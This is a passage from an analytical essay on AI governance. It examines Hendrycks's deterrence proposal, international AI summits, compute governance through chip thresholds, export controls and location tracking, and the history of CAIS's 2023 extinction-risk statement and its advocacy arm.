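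Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an "intelligence recursion" is a usable red line. They use the term for AI research done entirely by AI systems, with each generation designing the next. They expect this to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that threats can work without a precise line. For example, the United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks would lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet no country has shut down the US power grid.

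A vague threat can deter, but it is hard to tell when this red line has been crossed. A laboratory can automate its research gradually and keep a few people in charge of decisions that they nearly always approve. Outsiders could not easily tell whether that counted as fully autonomous. Rivals would have to learn this from spies, since a satellite can show the size of a data centre but not how much of the research people still direct. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake normal work for one and attack without cause. CAIS funds AI Frontiers and Hendrycks edits it, so he published a serious criticism of his own proposal.

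Another objection concerns what sabotage costs the victim. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argued that a country which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. The argument is easier to follow with symbols. Let p be the chance that a project survives sabotage, V the value of succeeding, and C whatever else the country loses by trying. Racing is then worthwhile if:

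p × V > C

If sabotage destroys only the project, C is small and even a slim chance of success is worth taking. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that C would be large, because the country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, and rivals would take its refusal to negotiate as proof of hostile intentions and could escalate. This is a fair answer, but they also argue that rivals would risk a war because superintelligence brings total dominance, which means that V is enormous. If so, the leading country has an equally strong reason to keep going. Only a very severe punishment would then deter it, and that could start the war the policy is meant to avoid.

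The attacker would run that risk too. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr, who wrote the RAND critique with Rehman, thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI projects much more fragile than he does. They argue that data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most laboratories have lax security, and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

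Delaney later split the argument into three claims and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

- China expects the United States to disempower it if the Americans alone build superintelligence: 70%.
- China then sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months: 60%.
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25%. They are one researcher's judgement, and small changes to them greatly affect the result, since 80% for each claim would give 51%. The calculation also omits the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States never races because it fears sabotage. China then has no need to attack, so the second claim is false even though the policy has worked.

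Mazarr's deeper disagreement with Hendrycks and Khoja is about how superintelligence would arrive. He expects many small advances, faster in some fields than in others, so that no country faces a single moment of defeat. They think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Nobody can settle this from past progress, because automating research might break the pattern.

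The disagreement leads to opposite advice about data centres. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI, and to disperse and harden their data centres in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for an AI industry that could survive an attack. Under MAIM, heavy protection can look like preparation for a race, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM might forgo the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what is going on.

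That advice conflicts with the nonproliferation part of the strategy. Foreign spies who can get in to check on a model may also be able to steal it, and weak security helps criminals too. Agreed inspections would avoid this conflict by letting a country show its rivals what they need to know while keeping everyone else out. They would also reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. Work on verification is therefore useful whether or not the threat of sabotage is credible, and Delaney recommends it to both sides of the debate.

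### Summits and the Manchester Compact

Most of what governments have done since 2023 belongs to the weaker half of Hendrycks's list. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed, so the summit succeeded at setting an agenda. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy models if they could not keep the risks below limits the companies would set themselves. Anthropic was one of them, and less than two years later it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

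The consensus weakened at the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill the industry. In September 2025 an American official told the United Nations that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. Two months earlier, China had proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. China may sincerely want common rules, but it would also gain influence from hosting the organisation that writes them.

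In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed one specific limit on AI, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government can verify the other's compliance, but neither has much reason to cheat, since a government that let AI decide would endanger itself.

The Council of Europe also opened a binding treaty for signature in September 2024. Krasodomski and colleagues describe it as a framework on human rights, democracy and the rule of law that countries outside Europe can join. It lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, so it does little about a military race.

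Britain is now trying to revive the subject of control. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree that humans always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office published his appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to the red line Hendrycks and Khoja propose. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". This would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

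The reporting and the checks are the most promising parts, because other countries could see whether a government had set them up. The central principle is harder to apply. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that today's methods for keeping AI safe have serious weaknesses, and that nobody can yet show they would hold up on more powerful systems. A government could sign the compact in good faith and still not know how to comply, unless it was willing to stop developers from building systems that nobody could show to be controllable.

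The G20 is a sensible place to seek a compact on AI safety, since the United States and China are both members. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. But the G20 works by consensus and has no power to enforce its declarations, so either country could block the compact, or sign it and ignore it.

Britain is also putting the international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). One argument for this order is that most frontier developers are abroad, and a British law would reach only what they do or sell in Britain. But Trager and colleagues recommended building national regulators alongside the international system, because certification requires a regulator to certify. If Britain waits for the G20 talks and they fail,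 it will have neither the compact nor a dedicated AI law.

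## Compute governance

An agreement to limit AI needs something inspectors can check, and Hendrycks thinks computing hardware is the best candidate. Officials can find out who has the chips to train a model, but nobody can tell from outside what the model can do. He treats compute mainly as a way to enforce other rules. A regulator that knows which companies have the most chips knows whom to inspect, and a government that controls the chip supply can penalize developers by cutting it off, which they can't ignore.

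### Why chips are easier to control

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and any number of people can use the copies at once. A chip is a physical object that somebody has to manufacture, buy and ship, and nobody else can use it while one company is using all its capacity. A large training run is also hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips in a building with a lot of cooling and electricity.

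Compute is also excludable, meaning a supplier or government can stop people from getting it. A few companies, including Nvidia and Google, design most advanced AI chips. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes the vast majority of them, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The chips also need specialised memory, which is in short supply, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). A government with authority over any of these suppliers can affect buyers worldwide.

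Finally, compute is quantifiable. Manufacturers publish the speed of each chip, so an official who knows how many chips a company has can estimate its computing capacity. The size of a dataset is much less informative. Hendrycks points out that 25 gigabytes could hold all the text in Wikipedia or one album of high-definition photographs.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues list nearly the same properties, but count the small number of suppliers separately. They think governments could use compute to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial projects, and enforce rules. Several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI, and the group disagreed about which measures, if any, would be desirable.

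To show that compute is easy to track, Hendrycks uses a picture of an ASML machine that costs $200 million and fills 40 freight containers. He describes it as a tool "used as compute", but it is a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon to make chips and does no AI computing itself. The mistake matters because chips are harder to track, since people can smuggle them in a suitcase. Controls on the machines limit how many advanced chips a country can make in future, while controls on chips limit what its developers can use now.

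### Thresholds in FLOP and FLOP/s

Hendrycks suggests that a regulator could apply stricter rules to models above a threshold in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer does each second. Legal thresholds for models use FLOP, the total number of operations in training. Training for twice as long on the same chips doubles the FLOP but leaves the FLOP/s unchanged.

A common rule of thumb for the total is:

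Training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute.

Hendrycks also suggests extra audits for any organisation with at least 1,000 chips as good as Nvidia's A100. An A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. Real training runs reach perhaps 40% of the maximum, because chips spend time waiting for data. For 1,000 chips, this gives:

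1,000 × 312 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10^17 FLOP/s

10^26 ÷ (1.25 × 10^17) ≈ 800 million seconds ≈ 25 years

The same chips would need about 2.5 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. An organisation such as a university, or a company that runs other people's models for customers, could therefore own enough chips to face Hendrycks's audits without ever training a model that crosses a legal threshold. A start-up that owns no chips could rent 100,000 for three months and train a model above 10^26 FLOP. A regulator can use a rule about chips to get warning before training begins, and a rule about total FLOP to identify the models that most need examining.

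Limits on speed make more sense for hardware than for models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a limit on total operations (FLOP) for models and one on operations per second (FLOP/s) for data centres. American export officials use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16, or 4,992. In November 2026 the United States set a limit of 12,000,000 TPP for some foreign data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

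The table converts each threshold into a number of A100 chips. For thresholds in FLOP, this is the number of chips that would reach the threshold in 90 days at 40% of maximum speed. For the others, it is the number of chips whose combined maximum speed equals the threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | A100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| EU guideline for what counts as a general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP | 100 |
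| EU presumption that a model poses systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 |
| California's 2025 law on frontier models | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 |
| Biden's order, models (President Trump revoked it in 2025) | 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 |
| Biden's order, data centres | 10^20 FLOP/s | 320,000 |
| Hendrycks's suggested audits | 1,000 A100s | 1,000 |
| US export rule, November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP | 2,400 |

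Llama 3.1 is above the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk but below California's compute threshold. A model above the EU's threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its provider can argue that it is not dangerous enough to qualify, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model that is dangerous enough.

### The cost of the largest training runs

A threshold that applies to one or two developers today may apply to dozens in a few years. According to Hendrycks, the compute that developers use to train leading models doubles about every six months, which is fourfold growth a year. The computing power that a dollar buys doubles about every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.32-fold a year. Spending on the largest training runs must therefore grow each year by a factor of:

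4 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 3

If a run costs $100 million and the cost triples every year, a leading run five years later will cost about $24 billion.

Both rates are close to later estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that training compute for frontier models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. It also estimated that chips' performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. Together, these rates imply that spending grows 3.1- to 3.8-fold a year. But when its researchers estimated the cost of leading runs directly, they found that it had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, so threefold may be somewhat high.

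Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely. According to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News, capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise by another 75% in 2026. If total spending grew 1.75-fold each year while spending on the largest training run tripled, that run's share of the total would grow about 1.7-fold each year.

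Rising training costs help regulators for now because few companies can afford to train the most capable models. But a fixed compute threshold covers more developers over time. If training compute grows fourfold each year, the largest run uses ten times as much compute after about 20 months, and smaller developers follow. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

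### Finding the chips and the customers

The simplest way to monitor compute is to look for large data centres. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a site, but Hendrycks notes that officials may not know how many AI chips it contains or what the chips are being used for.

A chip registry would be more precise. Each manufacturer would record the serial numbers of its chips and who bought them, and owners would report any resale, as people do with cars. Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry. A registry would be fairly easy to start because so few companies make the chips, but it would miss those already sold unless their owners came forward. This gap would shrink as data centres replaced old chips with faster ones. The registry would also depend on accurate resale reports, which smugglers would not provide.

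A registry shows who owns a chip but not who is using it. Many developers rent computing power from cloud companies, so Hendrycks suggests "know your customer" checks like those banks make. The cloud company would identify each customer and its owners, and would refuse anyone under sanctions. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report foreigners training large models.

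Cloud companies can also act faster than customs officers, because they can cut off a customer within minutes, while a chip that has gone abroad is hard to recall. However, a customer can hide behind a shell company or divide its work among several providers. Dividing the work is difficult during training, because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data. It is much easier when a finished model is answering users' questions, since each data centre can handle different users.

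### Can developers manage with less compute?

If developers can build dangerous models with little compute, controlling chips is a poor way to prevent them. Researchers keep finding more efficient algorithms, and Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 FLOP after 27 months. Training on 1,000 A100s would then take 2.5 years instead of 25.

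Hendrycks writes that it would be decades before anyone could train a system like GPT-4 on a basic graphics chip, which seems too confident given the trends above. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A good consumer graphics card from that time could do about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year, one ten-thousandth as much. If better algorithms and chips together narrow the gap by a factor of 3.7 each year, they will close it in about seven years. This extrapolation is rough because some improvements in algorithms work well only for large models.

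More efficient algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, so the most capable models still come from the largest data centres. But some dangers don't depend on who is ahead. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when a hundred organisations can afford to train it. A compute threshold can only delay the spread of such models, so its value depends on whether governments use the time to build defences. Legislators also have to decide whether to raise a threshold as the largest training runs grow or lower it to keep covering the same abilities.

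Some specialised models need little compute. In an experiment published in 2022, researchers changed a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that program would have fallen far below it. Sastry and colleagues accept that such systems need other controls. For example, governments could restrict the ingredients of chemical weapons.

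Training thresholds also miss the compute used to run a model. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute per puzzle. A company could therefore train a model just below a threshold and make it more capable by running it for longer on each task. Limits on chips address this better than limits on training, because longer answers require more chips or more time. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of a capable model, even if someone else trained it.

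Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to deal with. In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere took an open-weight Chinese model with 32 billion parameters and trained it on 1,000 worked answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the result beat OpenAI's o1-preview in competition mathematics. The chips could have done at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP in that time, one four-millionth of California's threshold. Training the original Chinese model took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

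The new model was much cheaper to make only because other developers had already paid to train the first two. Rules can require developers of the most capable models to look for customers who are collecting answers in bulk. But developers can't stop anyone from distilling an open-weight model, and a limit on chips would have to be impossibly strict to prevent a 26-minute training run.

### Export controls and smuggling

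The United States has used its influence over chips mainly to hold back China. In October 2022 the Biden administration began to require licences to export some advanced chips to China. In January 2025, shortly before Biden left office, his administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences in much of the world and restricted exports of the weights of some models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

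The United States then loosened its policy towards China. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case. The payment gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds.

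Until November 2026 a Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting chips it was not allowed to import and using them over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. BIS took the same position in 2014, before renting AI chips was a large business.

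On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a rule to close the gap, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster, anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. A data centre that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence before it starts providing that much computing to Chinese ones. Centres that were already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one.

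The limit is fairly low. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach it. At 40% of their maximum speed, they would take about a year to do 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to do 10^26. The limit applies to all the covered customers at a data centre together, and to groups of data centres that work as one.

A Chinese company could still rent just under the limit from each of several unconnected centres. This would be awkward for training a large model but less of a problem for running one. The rule also depends on what exporters know. Under American export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is very likely, so a seller can't ignore warning signs, but a well-disguised customer may still get through.

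The rule also aims to make it harder to send chips on to China by requiring licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies. It formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

Smuggling has continued throughout the period of export controls. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips into China. He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips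 into China in 2024. Even 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in about ten months if they were in one data centre. But smugglers probably sell to many buyers, few of whom could assemble a cluster that size without attracting attention.

Export controls have some use despite smuggling, because smuggled chips cost more and come without normal support or a reliable supply. Hendrycks claims that governments can track compute "from chip fabrication to its use in data centers", but nobody has built a system that does this. Export controls also do little for safety inside the United States, because they affect who gets the chips but don't require an American company with a million of them to do any extra testing of its models.

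Export controls also encourage China to make its own chips, after which American rules would matter less. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive argues that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it makes money from selling more chips, but the controls do give China a reason to make its own. How quickly China catches up depends partly on whether it can get advanced lithography machines.

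### Checking where a chip is

Smuggling would be harder if chips could prove where they were. Hendrycks wrote in 2024 that mechanisms for this did not yet exist but could probably use security features already in the hardware. The most discussed method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Because no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

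Distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 km away. It can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 km away, because a response from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but can't make it seem closer.

This method has weaknesses. A slow answer may only mean that the network is busy. A smuggler can disconnect the chip from the internet, and somebody who extracts its secret key could have another device answer in its place. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that such checks are feasible at a significant cost and would give investigators leads. It warns that policymakers have given too little attention to the shortcomings. It recommends combining the checks with physical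 inspections, and having an independent organisation run the servers so that chip companies don't have to report on their own customers.

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require such checks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do the tracking. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

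On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would itself require foreign "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence. The tool verifies the identity and location of Nvidia's products so that BIS can audit them, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). This makes it hard to argue that location checks are impossible, but the requirement is private and covers only customers Nvidia knows about. Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling by itself.

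The bill may also be weaker than its supporters suggest. The version that a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including signals from the chip, statements from the owner and "periodic" inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out that smugglers can prepare for an inspection if they know when it will happen. Rehman has no legal training, but nuclear inspectors make some visits at short notice for the same reason. The department would also have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

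The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control bills that lawmakers want to attach to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Another, the AI OVERWATCH Act, entered the Senate's version of the defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). For at least 18 months, it would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. That month, Chow (2026) reported that Beijing had denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains.

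Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills on 3 December (Politico, cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders had not released the final text of the defence bill by the next day, so none of the three bills was law.

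### Privacy and power

A location check reveals little about what a chip is doing, so inspectors would need more information to confirm that a country is not secretly training a powerful model. Hendrycks suggests hardware that could detect whether chips are connected in the large clusters that training requires. Sastry and colleagues also consider systems that would monitor what the chips are computing. This monitoring could expose personal data or a company's methods, so they recommend techniques that would confirm a fact about a training run without revealing the rest. They also want governments to exempt small amounts of compute, which would keep most researchers and nearly all private individuals out of the system.

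Some other proposals would let officials control chips after they are sold. Manufacturers could limit how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which would make it less useful for large training runs. A chip could also stop working unless it received permission from a remote authority. A government could use this to enforce a ban quickly, but a hacker who took over the system could shut down hospitals and banks that rely on the same hardware.

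Foreign buyers already worry about backdoors in American chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American export controls. Nvidia denied there were any, and its chief security officer argued that kill switches in chips would help hackers and hostile governments. If American chips did contain kill switches, other countries would have a much stronger reason to buy elsewhere, and the United States would lose the influence that makes compute governance possible.

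The properties that make compute easy to govern also make control over it easy to abuse. A government that can deny chips to a reckless developer can also deny them to a political opponent or to a competitor of a company it favours. Hendrycks doesn't discuss this kind of misuse in his pages on compute, but Sastry and colleagues do. They recommend using such controls only where acting after the harm would be too late, with legal safeguards and regular reviews of which chips the rules cover.

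They also describe a system in which a very large training run could start only if several parties approved it. The United States and China might each hold a digital key, so that neither could misuse the system alone. This would protect against abuse by one government better than American control of the supply does, but it would also give each country a veto over the other's most advanced AI. Neither is likely to accept that while it thinks it can win the race.

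## The 2023 extinction-risk statement and the move into policy work

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded CAIS in 2022 as a research organisation. It began to campaign and lobby on AI policy while Hendrycks was preparing the textbook.

### CAIS before the statement

In its first year, CAIS did technical research and "field-building", or drawing people into AI safety research and giving them what they needed to do it. The ML safety course was one field-building project. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* also lists a workshop and a trojan detection contest at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. Hendrycks and his co-authors had suggested such a contest in their 2021 agenda.

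In February 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened a computing cluster that safety researchers could use for free. By November about 200 people had used it for 63 projects, according to CAIS's year-in-review newsletter, *AISN #28* (2023). CAIS also hosted a dozen academic philosophers for seven months, and they wrote 21 papers on topics such as power-seeking AI.

Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, which awarded CAIS $5.16 million in November 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* describes CAIS as doing "technical research and field-building". Open Philanthropy changed the description to "research, field-building, and advocacy" for its next general grant, of about $4.0 million in 2023. In October 2023 it awarded an exit grant of about $1.9 million, a final payment that gives an organisation time to find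 other donors.

### A statement of 22 words

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a statement urging the world to make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested keeping it to one sentence.

CAIS first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement then reached several major AI companies, where some employees signed it. CAIS verified each signature by email or personal contact.

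More than 350 people had signed by the day of publication, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who shared that award and led AI research at Meta, did not. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leader from Meta had signed, and CIO Dive, a trade publication, found no signers from Amazon or Hugging Face.

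Two months earlier another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had published a letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. More than 1,000 people signed it, but few worked at the leading AI companies. The CAIS statement was much easier for an executive to sign because it didn't ask anyone to stop anything. Hendrycks told Roose that CAIS had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list would weaken the message. Experts could agree that there was a problem even if they disagreed about the remedy. Hendrycks's overview, which contains twenty proposals, came out the following month.

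The statement was also meant to create common knowledge, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. An executive who worried in private might have kept quiet for fear of seeming eccentric. Once competitors and famous scientists had signed, everyone knew that the worry was widespread and that everyone else knew it too. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

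### What it achieved

The statement made the front page of the *New York Times*, and the BBC, Reuters, CNN and many others covered it. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared it online and wrote that "the government is looking very carefully at this". When asked about it, the White House press secretary said the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. That September the president of the European Commission quoted the statement in full in her annual address to the European Parliament.

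At the end of the year the Center for AI Safety wrote that the statement had "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders" in the United States and Britain. The evidence for this is thin. Sunak's reply shows only that he had noticed the statement, and the press secretary's answer was general enough to fit almost any question about AI. Both governments had also begun working on the subject before the statement. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May, and Britain had announced a task force on advanced models in April.

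A week after publishing the statement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described in its newsletter a rapid change of attitude at the White House. A few months earlier, the press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction, and now a federal research plan called for work on existential risk from AI. The White House had released that plan on 23 May, a week before the statement, so the statement can't have caused it, though it may have reinforced the change in attitude.

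The statement's influence is harder to judge in Britain. Sunak announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park about a week after the statement, and CAIS advised the British task force on the summit's scientific programme. The statement, the executives' own meetings with Sunak, the pause letter and the release of GPT-4 that March may each have helped to put catastrophic risk on the agenda, but no published work separates their effects.

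The statement's clearest result is its list of signers. After May 2023, it was harder for a company to dismiss extinction as a fringe concern, because its own chief executive might be on record calling it a global priority. People still use the list this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025), which records company leaders' public statements about extreme risks, names four signers from Anthropic, all among its seven co-founders: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah.

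### The critics

Some critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and people at Human Rights Watch, thought the statement drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as urgent too. The Center for AI Safety added that the same policies can help with both kinds of risk. It supported proposals from the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, to make developers legally liable for harm and to let people override an AI system's decisions.

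The reply is convincing about policy, since liability, for instance, would also help the victims of a biased hiring program. It is less convincing about attention, because front pages have limited space and the one sentence that appeared there was about extinction. CAIS had mentioned the other risks in the statement's introduction, which far fewer people read.

Critics also complained that the statement served the companies whose leaders signed it, because it made their products sound very powerful and could encourage rules that favoured them over smaller competitors. Altman had already told the Senate that he favoured government licences for advanced models. Supporters pointed out that most of the signers were academics, who had no stake in keeping competitors out. This is a fair defence of the statement, but it doesn't explain much about why the executives signed. The month the statement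 came out, Altman also threatened to withdraw OpenAI from Europe over the EU's planned AI rules, then partly retracted the threat, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*.

DW, the German broadcaster, also noted that the statement didn't specify the risks, how to reduce them or who should do it. Hendrycks had deliberately left out remedies to get more signatures, and it worked. But the omission also let a company's chief executive sign, get credit for candour and carry on as before. The signatories included both people who wanted to ban advanced AI and people who were racing to build it.

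### The Action Fund

Two months after the statement, Hendrycks and others formed the CAIS Action Fund to advocate legislation. They needed a separate organisation because CAIS is a charity, and American tax law restricts how much charities may lobby. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) organisation, which can make lobbying its main activity. Donors can deduct gifts to CAIS from their taxable income, but not gifts to the Action Fund.

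It started small. Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits' tax filings, gives these figures for the Action Fund for 2023, which cover about half a year:

| Item | 2023 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 |
| Expenses | $139,139 |
| Assets | $607,985 |
| Employees | 2 |

Over half of the Action Fund's spending was the $80,208 paid to its director, Varun Krovi. Hendrycks was its unpaid president. In the same year, Open Philanthropy awarded CAIS about $5.9 million in general support, more than forty times what the Action Fund spent. Some CAIS staff also worked on advocacy, so the comparison understates the policy work, but most of the resources clearly still went to research and field-building.

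Krovi had been a chief of staff in Congress and had worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*. In July 2024 CAIS and the Action Fund held a launch event in Washington, where Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, and French Hill, a Republican representative, spoke. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) describes two campaigns for federal money that year. In one, the Action Fund helped organise a letter in which more than 80 technology organisations asked Congress to fully fund NIST's work on AI. In the other, it organised a letter from members of both parties, and says it secured $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that then tested advanced models. The Action Fund's best-known effort was co-sponsoring SB 1047 in California.

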